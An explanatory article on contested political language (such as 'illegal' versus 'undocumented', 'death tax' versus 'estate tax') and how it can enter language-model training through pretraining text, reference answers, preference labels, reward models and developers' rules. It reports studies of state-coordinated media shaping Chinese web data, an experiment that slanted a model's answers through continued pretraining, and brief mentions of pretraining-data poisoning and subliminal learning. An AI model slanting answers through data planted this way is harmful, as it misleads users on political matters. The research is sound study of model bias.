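# Political neutrality in AI answers and the influence of contested language on model training

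## What is contested political language, and how can it capture a training target?

A contested term is a word or phrase that signals which side of a political dispute the speaker is on, or whose meaning the sides disagree about. Political scientists and philosophers have studied such terms for decades, mostly in speeches, newspapers and opinion surveys. The terms now also matter for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to write by imitating text and by scoring well on ratings. If the text or the ratings favour one side's term, a model can learn it as the ordinary name and use it with everybody.

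Suppose a state is deciding whether to issue driving licences to foreigners who live there without legal permission. One pollster asks whether "undocumented migrants" should be able to get a licence, and another asks the same question about "illegal immigrants". The word "undocumented" presupposes that what these people lack is paperwork, which some office could in principle supply. The word "illegal" presupposes that breaking the law is the main fact about them, and it describes the person, rather than an act, as illegal. Neither a yes nor a no challenges the presupposition, so someone who replies that undocumented migrants should not get licences has still called them undocumented.

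Each side of the immigration debate objects to the other's word for immigrants without legal status. In Mother Jones' *Anti-Immigrant Language Is Rising*, Lindsay Schubiner of the advocacy group Western States Center argues that "illegal" accuses people of a crime, and other advocates point out that immigration cases are typically civil matters. Critics of "undocumented" object that it makes a violation of the law sound like missing paperwork, and that many of the people it describes have plenty of documents. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used this pair, among others, to test how models react to wording. They accept that the two labels may not be strict synonyms and treat the presuppositions as part of the political signal. That seems right, since requiring exact synonyms would leave almost no rival labels to study.

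### Labels, disputed words and slogans

"Undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants" are rival labels for the same people, and both sides can agree on who belongs to the group. The American Economic Association's *The power of word choice* (2023) gives other American pairs. Republicans say "death tax" where Democrats say "estate tax", and "gun control" where Democrats say "gun safety". The estate tax falls on property that people leave when they die. About 50,500 estates owed it in 2001, or 2 percent of the people who died that year, according to the Tax Policy Center's *I was framed!*, so "death tax" wrongly suggests that everyone is charged. The statute's own name, "estate tax", can also sway people. The pollster Frank Luntz, who advised Republicans on wording, explained in 2004 that the public would not support repeal under that name because "estate" sounds wealthy.

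Opposing sides both use words like "fairness" and "freedom" but disagree about what they cover. In a tax debate, both sides will say they want a fair system. One means that people should keep what they have earned, while the other means that those who have the most should pay the most. Replacing "fair" with another word does not help resolve this disagreement.

A slogan is a contested term or short phrase that someone coined or spread to win support for a position. Many slogans express a whole claim, such as "no human being is illegal" or, from the opposing side, "what part of 'illegal' don't you understand?" A claim is easier to dispute openly than a label. Slogans and labels overlap. Campaigners spread the label "death tax" as a slogan, and a successful slogan may become a label that people use without thinking of the campaign.

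### Why some disputes over words do not end

The standard account of words like "fairness" comes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), he asked why people keep arguing about what counts as art or democracy after they notice that they use the word differently, which should ordinarily end the argument. He answered that for some concepts, such argument is part of using them properly.

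He illustrated this with an invented sport, something like skittles. The game has no points, no judges and no end of season. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, another for swerve. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" and try to convert the rest, both to the team and to their standard for judging bowling. From this Gallie drew seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

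1. It is appraisive: to apply it is to credit someone with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement is internally complex.
3. People can rank its parts in different orders of importance without absurdity.
4. It is open to revision as circumstances change, in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each party knows that others contest its use, and has some appreciation of their criteria.
6. All parties trace the concept to a shared exemplar whose authority they accept.
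7. It is plausible that their competition sustains or develops what the exemplar achieved.

Without the last two conditions, an essentially contested concept would look just like two separate ideas confused under one "epithet or slogan". Democracy is his main political case. It may mean primarily that a majority can choose and remove governments, that every citizen has an equal chance of reaching office, or that citizens take a continuous part in political life. He found only two descriptions of social justice, that people of merit receive their due and that those who co-operate are assured a decent life, a contrast close to the tax argument above.

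Gallie admitted that none of his real examples fits all seven conditions exactly, and the seventh is the weakest. He asked whether competition over "democracy" might simply make conflict worse. The theory also explains little about rival labels, because a label like "death tax" does not credit anybody with an achievement.

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson had earlier described how one side can win a disputed word. In his 1938 article "Persuasive Definitions", and in later work summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, he distinguished a word's descriptive meaning, its tendency to produce beliefs, from its emotive meaning, its tendency to produce attitudes. A persuasive definition changes the descriptive meaning and keeps the emotive one. In his example, one speaker says that a friend with little schooling lacks culture. Another replies that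 culture "in the true and full sense" means imaginative sensitivity and originality, which the friend has plenty of. "Culture" is still a term of praise, but it now applies to different qualities. Stevenson called such words "prizes". He also described the reverse, the quasi-definition, which keeps the descriptive meaning and changes the emotive one.

Politics is full of both. Pruś and Aberdein (2022), in *Is Every Definition Persuasive?*, mention Ronald Reagan's "truly needy", a phrase that served to cut social benefits, and a definition of "wetlands" under George H. W. Bush that left some wetlands out so that investors could build on them. They also imagine someone who defines racism as any unequal treatment based on ethnicity, and who can then call a voter racist for backing an electoral law that favours minorities. (Confining the word to prejudice with institutional power behind it is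 the opposite manoeuvre.)

Philosophers disagree about whether persuasive definition is cheating. Richard Robinson called it "at best a mistake and at worst a lie", because people change their values while believing they are correcting their facts. Douglas Walton defended it as a kind of argument, because the audience can ask for reasons and weigh them if the speaker's intention is transparent. His defense depends on the audience being able to see the redefinition, and a chatbot's users do not see the definitions in its training material.

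### Does a change of wording move people?

In April 2013 the Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose copy American papers often print with few or no changes, banned "illegal immigrant" from its reports. Until then its style guide had recommended the phrase. Djourelova (2023), in *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, used the ban as a natural experiment, comparing outlets and readers that relied heavily on AP copy with those that relied on it less, before and after the ban.

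In the article's *Online Appendix* (2023), Djourelova measures how often "illegal immigrant" appears relative to "immigrant". The average fell from about 25 percent before the ban to 14 percent after it, and outlets with above-median reliance on the AP cut their use by about 7 percentage points more than the others. At daily print newspapers, almost all of that extra decline came from AP articles rather than the papers' own. So the wording spread mainly because papers copied text, and much less because their own writers changed habits.

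Opinion also shifted slightly. The American Economic Association reports that, after the ban, one standard deviation more reliance on AP copy in a county's newspapers was associated with 0.8 percentage points less support for increasing border security, about 2 percent of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. The shift was concentrated among moderates with less exposure to immigrants. It disappeared when Djourelova instead used reliance on Reuters, which changed its language later and less abruptly. She also found no effect on voting or on nine questions about other topics, including abortion and the economy.

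The design provides convincing evidence that something about the ban caused the shift, but it is less clear that the cause was a kinder label. The phrase disappeared from AP copy largely because writers stopped mentioning legal status directly, so readers also got less information. Earlier survey experiments, collected in Djourelova's appendix, suggest that this omission matters. Of the five that compared "undocumented" with "illegal" in some form, three found that "undocumented" lowered hostile or restrictive answers by 8 to 11 percent, and two found no effect. In one study, replacing "illegal immigrants" with just "immigrants" lowered such answers by 29 percent.

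Wording affects people's opinions, but the effect is mostly small and can be smaller than campaigners believe. "If you want to kill the estate tax, call it a death tax," Luntz advised in a memo that circulated widely among Republicans. Business Insider's *Republicans say 'death tax' while Democrats say 'estate tax'* reports that he had found a 10-point swing. But when the National Election Studies tested the two names on randomly chosen respondents in 2002, 72 percent favoured repealing the "estate tax" and 75 percent the "death tax", according to Good Authority's *public relations and the death tax*. *Public Ignorance and Estate Tax Repeal*, by Krupnikov, Levine and colleagues, notes that opposition to taxing inheritances was also decades old by then.

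These effect sizes for newspaper readers do not carry over to language models. The copying in the AP episode matters more for training, because a single style guide entry changed what hundreds of outlets printed, and models learn from text like theirs.

### How developers train a model

A language model is a program that uses billions of adjustable numbers to give a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts these numbers so that the model better matches, or scores higher on, a training target that developers choose. The target can be example answers, ratings, a reward score or written rules.

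In pretraining, the target is a huge collection of web pages, books and articles, and the model learns to predict each next word. The penalty for a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If the next word in a certain kind of article is "illegal" seven times out of ten and "undocumented" the other three, a well-trained model will give them probabilities of 70 percent and 30 percent.

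A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers fine-tune it on reference answers, which are examples of good replies. Annotators, people whom developers pay to write, rate or label text, write some of these answers, and other models generate many of the rest. Fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic as pretraining, but on a much smaller set of text, made up of replies that show how an assistant should talk.

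Next, an annotator or a model compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The recorded choice is called a preference label. Developers use many such labels to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. They fit the scores so that the probability of answer A beating answer B equals 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, whose strength is usually written β, limits how far the language model moves from its starting point.

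Annotators' small leanings can grow at this stage. Suppose annotators compare two answers that differ only in a label, and pick one of them 60 percent of the time. The two scores then differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If training reached its optimum, it would multiply the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.41/β). With β at 0.1, even odds would become about 58 to 1. This is not a forecast, because real training stops short of the optimum and reward models are noisy, but any β below 1 tends to exaggerate the annotators' lean.

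Many developers also write a behaviour specification, which describes how their model should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. Developers can use such a document in training by giving it to annotators as instructions, having a model criticise and rewrite draft answers against it, or basing scoring rules on it. A grader, which is a language model that scores another model's answers against written instructions, can apply those rules to far more answers than any team of annotators could. Developers use graders in tests as well as in training, so a problem that a grader misses in training can also go unnoticed in tests.

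### Capture

Contested language captures a training target when the target uses one side's wording as the neutral description. A target can include a contested term without being captured if it attributes the term to its users, as when a reference answer mentions what Republicans call the "death tax." But if the same answer has the heading "How the death tax works," it uses the term as the tax's ordinary name, and fine-tuning on it teaches the model to do the same.

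Capture can occur at every stage of training, but more easily at some than at others. Pretraining text contains both sides' terms along with clues about who uses them, so one side's term can appear more often without capturing the target. Capture becomes a risk when texts with a neutral register, such as wire reports and encyclopaedias, all use one side's term, because the model then learns it as part of plain factual prose. Reference answers are the most direct route, because the assistant learns to use their wording as its own. Preference labels can favour a term even if the annotators don't care about it, because the better-written answers may have tended to contain it. A behaviour specification can prescribe a term or introduce one through an example, and a rule that asks only for "neutral language" leaves the choice to whoever applies it. A grader instructed to mark down loaded wording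 will catch only the words it recognises as loaded.

A disputed word can capture a training target through its definition. If a scoring rule rewards "fair" proposals and defines fair as reducing inequality, it settles Gallie's dispute about social justice in favour of one party. A slogan captures the target when an answer uses its claim as a premise. Both cases omit Gallie's fifth condition, the awareness that other people contest the usage.

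Contested language can capture a training target without anyone intending it. The electoral survey behind Djourelova's results included response options such as fining businesses "that hire illegal immigrants", in its own wording, both before and after the AP ban. Its drafters probably took the phrase for ordinary English. Capture also differs from a model's tendency to adapt to the terms in a user's question, which Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured, because a captured term appears even when the user has not used a contested term.

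### Why a neutral synonym is sometimes missing

Stevenson's rough test for how much feeling a word carries beyond its description was to compare it with a phrase that has the same descriptive meaning and less emotive force. Such a phrase can often replace rival labels, because the sides agree on what they are naming and a writer can use facts that both accept. The estate tax, for example, can be called "a tax on property left at death". The AP's approved substitutes were phrases such as "living in the country without legal permission", which describe an act or a situation rather than label the person. These phrases are clumsy, though, and AP writers more often left legal status out. To a reader who thinks that status is the point of the story, the omission is slant, a tilt towards one side even where every stated fact is correct.

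Replacing a loaded word with a neutral paraphrase fails for essentially contested concepts. Stevenson's descriptive equivalent of "democracy", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, was "government where rule is by popular vote". That phrase is less emotive, but it is close to one of the rival descriptions on Gallie's list, the one that puts elections first. Someone who thinks democracy is mainly about participation would reject it as the other side's definition. Any paraphrase short enough to be useful will rank some parts of the concept above others, and that ranking is what people dispute. A writer can still say which sense is meant and who holds it, as in "fair in the sense of rewarding contribution". Slogans need the same treatment, because a slogan paraphrased in neutral words still makes a claim.

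Terms can also stop being neutral over time. According to Mother Jones, "illegal" was standard in mainstream immigration coverage before 2010. "Estate tax" is the name in the statute, but using it now suggests that the speaker is probably a Democrat. A model trained on several decades of news archives learns from both the old standard terms and the new ones.

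## How does political wording get into a model's training data and rewards?

Models learn most of their vocabulary from pretraining text, which the developers of ChatGPT, Claude and most other commercial models do not publish. Researchers therefore search open datasets and look for signs that commercial models learned from similar text.

### State media phrases in web text

The most thorough search of this kind concerns China. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two collections of what they call state-coordinated media with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset with about 190 million Chinese web documents. One collection held 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the official doctrine of Xi Jinping.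 For each pair of documents, they counted the runs of five consecutive words and scored the similarity of the counts from 0 to 1. They treated a score of 0.2 or more as a match, a level at which human readers generally suspected copying.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent. That is roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The rate was higher among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, ranging from about 3 percent to 24 percent, with the highest figure for meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Most of the phrases had spread to other pages, much as AP wording spread through American newspapers, so blocking official sites would have removed little of this text.

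To test whether commercial models had been trained on such phrases, the team gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each of 1,000 twenty-word phrases that distinguish state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of them, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of CulturaX. Solomon Messing, a co-author, later repeated the test on newer models and reports on the personal site solomonmg that they complete the phrases at much higher rates. Memorised phrases are good evidence that a model was trained on a text, but they don't show that the text changed its answers.

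Waight and colleagues ran an experiment on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta trained on little Chinese text. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, or random CulturaX pages that belonged to neither set. Each version then went through the same English-language fine-tuning. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers to questions about China that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two sets also moved the answers in that direction, but less.

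One of the 144 questions was whether China is an autocracy, and the original model answered that it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country whose socialist system fully reflects "people's democracy". This is a persuasive definition in Stevenson's sense, because "democracy" is still a term of praise but now describes a different system of government. The model learned this definition from the articles, without a written rule requiring it.

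The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is the most useful part for studying wording because both sets cover similar events. The difference between them must come largely from how the articles were written, including emphasis and omission as well as vocabulary. The effect would probably not be the same size in commercial models, because 6,400 articles will change a model trained on little Chinese text more than one trained on billions of words of it.

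The effect was strongest when the questions were in Chinese, which suggested a way to test commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English. Both answers were shown in the same language, without labels. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions unrelated to China. The team then studied 37 other countries, each home to at least 70 percent of its language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models were more favourable to the government when asked in the local language than in English.

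People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, with or without state control. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this and say that none of their studies is decisive on its own. For China, the matching phrases, the memorised completions and the training experiment together make a strong case, but for the other countries there is only the correlation.

States also shape training text through censorship. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, found political differences between Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopaedia, and Chinese Wikipedia that reflect censorship. Both are common sources of training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers try to correct for censorship by filtering Russian-language text by topic, because Russian law suppresses dissent on some subjects and what remains online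 gives mostly the official view. People outside government can plant text too. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, show that this can be done through public discussion pages on other people's websites.

### Left and right in open datasets

The broadest count of political content in English training data comes from Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. They examined the training data of three open models, Pythia, Falcon 2 and OLMo 3. For OLMo 3, made by the Allen Institute for AI, they could also examine the reference answers and preference pairs. They took random samples, excluding code and mathematics, and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

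| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3, reference answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
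| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3, preference pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Every dataset leans left, and the two from the later stages lean furthest, although they contain less political content. The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifier that labelled the data missed more left-leaning text in testing. On news articles that people had already labelled, it found 75 percent of the right-leaning ones but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. A separate check, based on the known leanings of the news outlets in three of the pretraining datasets, also suggested a left lean.

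Ceron and colleagues then asked whether models take the positions that are common in their data. They gave the models 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each in 72 versions, and grouped the answers under eight policy issues such as migration and social welfare. Another classifier measured how often training documents supported or opposed each policy. The two sets of stances correlated at 0.88 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match.

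This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each correlation uses eight data points, one per policy issue. The four pretraining datasets also correlate with one another at 0.96, so a model would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own training data. Ceron and colleagues say their result is an association and does not show that changing the data would change the model.

They also counted stances, not words, and a document's wording doesn't always match its stance. A left-leaning document can mention the "death tax", and a neutral one can use the term without comment. Still, their list of topics suggests how the imbalance might affect vocabulary. Left-leaning documents focused more on affordable housing, renewable energy and minority rights, and right-leaning ones more on taxation, Christianity and gun laws. If one side writes most of the text on a topic, a model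 will tend to learn that topic in that side's terms, even from a dataset that is balanced overall.

### How one vocabulary spreads through reference answers

Reference answers are few compared with pretraining text, and few of them are political. Of the almost 145,000 in the OLMo 3 sample, only 523 leaned right. With numbers this small, a few writers can decide what the model says on a subject.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 reference answers, and 50 of them mention immigrants without legal status. One annotator wrote all 50 and always used "undocumented". Fine-tuning reduces the model's penalty by giving that word nearly all the probability in this context, and the other 9,950 answers contain no examples of a different term. The pretraining text did contain "illegal immigrant", but in news reports, speeches and comment threads rather than in the assistant's answers. The annotator may not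 have chosen the word for political reasons, since people often use the word that their newspaper uses.

Models are now often trained on text written by other models. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to guess which of five chatbots had written an answer. It was right 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. It was still right 88.9 percent of the time after they removed the punctuation and shuffled the words of each answer, so much of the difference lies in which words a model uses. For example, ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on".

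Fine-tuning copies these habits. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama and Gemma, on the same set of conversations written by ChatGPT. A classifier could tell the two models apart 96.5 percent of the time before the fine-tuning but only 59.8 percent afterwards, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. They also fine-tuned one copy of a third model, Qwen, on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell these two copies apart 98.9 percent of the time.

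None of these words is political, but a model learns "undocumented" from fine-tuning in the same way it learns "certainly". If one company's model uses a contested term as the ordinary name for something, models that other developers train on its answers will probably use the term too. The developers may never notice, because the answers look like good neutral prose.

Repeatedly training models on model-written text may also change how political text sounds. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) describes simulations in which models trained on tweets written by earlier models. The tweets stayed on political topics, but a growing share took no side. But a contested term is easier to mistake for the neutral description when the text around it sounds impartial.

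A model may even pick up a trait from text that does not mention it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told one model to be obsessed with cats and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats too, an effect known as subliminal learning. If this worked for political leanings, removing political text from a model's answers before training another model on them would not be enough to keep its slant out. But ordinary copying of words is the more pressing problem, since *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a way of fine-tuning that uses less computing power by training a small add-on and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

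### How preference labels exaggerate a small lean

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, is the formula that turns annotators' choices into rewards. For two answers with rewards r_A and r_B, it gives

odds of A beating B = e^(r_A − r_B)

If raters choose an answer with "undocumented migrants" over an otherwise identical one with "illegal immigrants" 60 percent of the time, the rate in the earlier example, the odds are 1.5. The reward gap is therefore ln 1.5, about 0.41.

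Reinforcement learning then maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the new model gives. At the best possible solution, no shift of probability from one answer to another can raise the total. This requires r − β ln(new / old) to be the same for every answer, and rearranging gives

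new probability = old probability × e^(r/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the same result with β multiplying the reward, so their β is one divided by this one.) Z cancels when two answers to the same request are compared:

new odds = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β) = old odds × 1.5^(1/β)

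With β = 0.1, the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, as given earlier. A model that had used each wording half the time would now use "undocumented" about 98 percent of the time.

| β | Share of the favoured wording, from 50% | Share of the favoured wording, from 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 87% |

If the starting model uses the wordings equally often, the trained model matches the raters only at β = 1. A weaker penalty can even make a wording that was rare in the starting model the trained model's usual one. This happens because the raters only said which answer they liked better, not how often the model should use each wording, but a 60 percent preference in training pushes the model to choose the favourite nearly every time.

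The example assumes that the two answers differ only in this wording, that the reward model learns the gap exactly, and that training reaches the optimum. In practice, raters judge whole answers, and developers may rescale the rewards, which changes the effect of a β of 0.1. The formula also gives the same result whether 100 raters each pick "undocumented" 60% of the time, or 60 always pick "undocumented" and 40 always pick "illegal". In both cases the model ends up with the word picked more often, so its wording depends heavily on who the raters are.

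Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum as training with a reward model, so the same arithmetic applies.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether raters prefer text with more of the words that chatbots are known for overusing. They first had two versions of Llama 3.2, the pretrained model and the one for users, continue about 10,000 medical abstracts. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the pretrained model's text and 124.9 times in the other model's, while "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. They then recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to resemble the annotators whom technology companies often hire. The recruits compared pairs of abstracts, one of which contained more of the words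 whose use had risen. They chose that abstract 52.4 percent of the time, a small but statistically significant preference.

This supports the idea that raters slightly prefer certain words, but the preference seems too small to explain the surge. At β = 0.1, a preference of 52.4 percent multiplies the odds by only 2.6, while "underscore" became 29 times as common. A rise that large would require a β of about 0.03, or less if raters were partly responding to other words in the abstract. Rater preference explains "nuanced" even less well, since raters chose the version that contained it only 46.6 percent of the time. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that the reference answers could have contributed too.

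### What reward models score highly

A reward model can also lean politically when none of its training labels are about politics. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic and in a similar style. Three published reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

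Ordinary preferences reflect many things at once, so Fulay and colleagues next trained reward models only to tell true statements from false ones. They used four datasets: facts about people and places from Wikipedia, school science questions, questions that often lead models to repeat common falsehoods, and 4,000 simple true and false statements written by other models. They trained three sizes of Pythia model on each dataset, and 11 of the 12 resulting models leaned left. Larger models usually leaned further left.

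To check whether political content had slipped into the factual datasets, Fulay and colleagues searched them for political keywords and read the matches. About 2 percent of one dataset was political, and less than 1 percent of the others. The political items included 35 science questions about climate change and 10 items about politicians. The researchers removed the political items before training the models in the 12 cases. A second search, in which GPT-3.5 checked 1,000 examples from each dataset, also found very little political content.

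They then tested whether writing style could explain the lean. For example, if false statements and right-leaning statements both contain "not" more often, a reward model could score both lower. A very simple model that looked only at short runs of words should then show the same lean. It did for the facts that models had written, but not for the other three datasets.

The cause of the lean is therefore unclear. GPT-3.5 may have worded the left-leaning statements more convincingly, and Fulay and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes. On a subject like climate, some left-leaning statements may be better supported by evidence, in which case their higher scores would not be a bias.

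A reward model starts out as a pretrained language model, so the lean may come from that model. Christian and colleagues found good evidence that reward models can inherit preferences this way. They had reward models score every word in the vocabulary as a response to a prompt asking for "the greatest thing ever" in one word. One developer had trained two of the reward models on the same preference data, starting from different pretrained models. The one built on Google's Gemma scored "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

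They then trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama on identical data. More preference data narrowed the gap, and roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of it. A similar gap with Qwen-based models did not close even with that much data. These differences do not match the divide between American parties. Llama-based models scored words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models scored words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Both parties also claim the word "freedom".

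Other studies make it harder to say that reward models lean left in general. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used seven reward models to score the possible answers to 493 American survey questions and compared the results with how 60 groups of people had answered. The scores best matched the answers of people from the South and people with less formal education, which doesn't fit the usual picture of a left-leaning chatbot. Two of the seven, UltraRM and a model from the OpenAssistant project, belong to families that Fulay and colleagues had found to lean left. The method may explain part of the contrast, because a reward model that scores all the answers about equally will match a group whose members disagree with one another, whatever their politics. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) used questions from the World Values Survey and found that reward models favour secular answers that stress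 self-expression.

A reward model's biases can also cancel out in an average. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 reward models for social stereotypes. The leading models scored stereotypes about race and religion lower than the alternatives but scored stereotypes about gender and occupation higher, so their overall bias was near zero. Political biases could cancel out in the same way if a model leaned left on climate and right on taxes. *CHARM* (2025) found that reward models can also favour the writing of particular language models. One model's vocabulary could therefore spread through rewards even if nobody trains on its answers.

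### Which stage matters most

Chatbots often lean further left than the pretrained models they come from, but *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) cautions that the later stages of training may not be the cause. Pretrained models often ignore the question or produce nonsense, and these noisy answers make any lean look smaller. A lean could be there from the beginning and only become visible once the model can answer properly.

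OLMo 3 is the best case for checking how each training stage affects a model's political positions, because researchers can inspect both the data and the model after each stage. Ceron and colleagues found that the pretrained version already took the same side as later versions on the policy issues they tested. The model's match with its training data rose only from 0.91 to 0.96 after fine-tuning on reference answers, with widely overlapping margins of error. But the reference answers took significantly stronger positions than the pretraining text on five of the eight issues, and the preference pairs did so on three. This suggests that pretraining sets the direction of the model's positions and that later stages can strengthen them.

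*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu et al., 2025) compared models' opinions on US Supreme Court cases with their training data and found no significant correlation with data from the later stages of training. The two studies used different models and questions, so their disagreement is hard to resolve.

Evidence from outside politics is also mixed. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), preference training barely changed a small OLMo 2 model's score on a test of social stereotypes, which was 0.591 after fine-tuning on reference answers, 0.599 after DPO and 0.594 after reinforcement learning. But in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), OLMo 3.1's preference for harmless options did not appear until DPO, when it jumped. A sister model whose DPO pairs ranked the quality of reasoning showed no such jump. The effect seems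 to depend more on what the preference pairs reward than on the training stage.

The evidence suggests that models get their political stance mostly from pretraining. This is clearest in the Chinese case, where changing the training text in an experiment changed the model's answers. Later training stages seem to matter more for word choice. Sun and colleagues showed that reference answers can override a model's habits of wording, and preference training can in theory turn a slight lean toward one term into near-certain use of it. But none of these studies followed a contested term like "illegal immigrant" through every stage of one model's training.

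It is usually impossible to tell where a commercial model's political wording comes from. Developers publish neither the training data nor the intermediate versions of the model, and a written rule or a web page that the model reads while answering can also change the words it uses.

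## What do developers' rules say about politics, and what can one line change?

Developers keep most of their training data secret but publish some of the rules they write for their models. Rules in a behaviour specification shape the model during training, where their influence mixes with that of the reference answers and ratings. Rules in a system prompt are instructions that the developer puts before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Because the system prompt is part of the model's input for every answer, one new line can change millions of answers on the same day without any training.

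### What the rules ask of wording

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains some of the most detailed rules on political answers. Under the October version, the model should discuss moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, without taking a stance. But it should say clearly that "fundamental human rights violations", such as genocide and slavery, are wrong. On controversial topics it should avoid "subjective terms" unless quoting someone or citing a source. It should also make the strongest case for each view and give each one space in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it.

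The rule on subjective terms lets a model mention the name "death tax" but not use it as its own. This only works for words the model recognises as subjective, so the rule doesn't stop a model from using "undocumented migrants" if it has learned that as the ordinary name.

The rule on space depends on both how widely a view is accepted and how well the evidence supports it, and the two can conflict. Many Americans believe that immigrants commit more crime than people born in the country, while most research finds that they commit less. That belief would get a large part of an answer about immigration and crime if space depended on acceptance alone, but only a sentence or two of correction if it depended on evidence. The rule doesn't specify how to weigh the two, or whether acceptance means agreement among experts, voters in the user's country or people worldwide.

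OpenAI treats objectivity as a default that developers and users can override. In one of its examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the approved answer is "No", followed by an argument. Without the instruction, the model would have declined to give an opinion or described both sides. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

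OpenAI has revised the document several times since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 2026 update that clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises. This guidance helps more with slogans than with labels. A model can correct the false premise in "Why does the death tax hit every family?", but "Should we repeal the death tax?" contains only a loaded name.

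A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a document reorganised around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. 林 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, adds that the model should not choose a viewpoint by guessing what the user prefers. Under that rule, the model should not treat the phrase "illegal immigrants" as a request for a conservative answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

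Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, Anthropic, January 2026) says that people on all sides of politics should "rightly" see Claude as fair and trustworthy. Claude should keep its political opinions to itself unless asked, as most professionals who deal with the public do. It should present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", and prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones "where possible". Companies that build products on Claude can change these defaults within limits.

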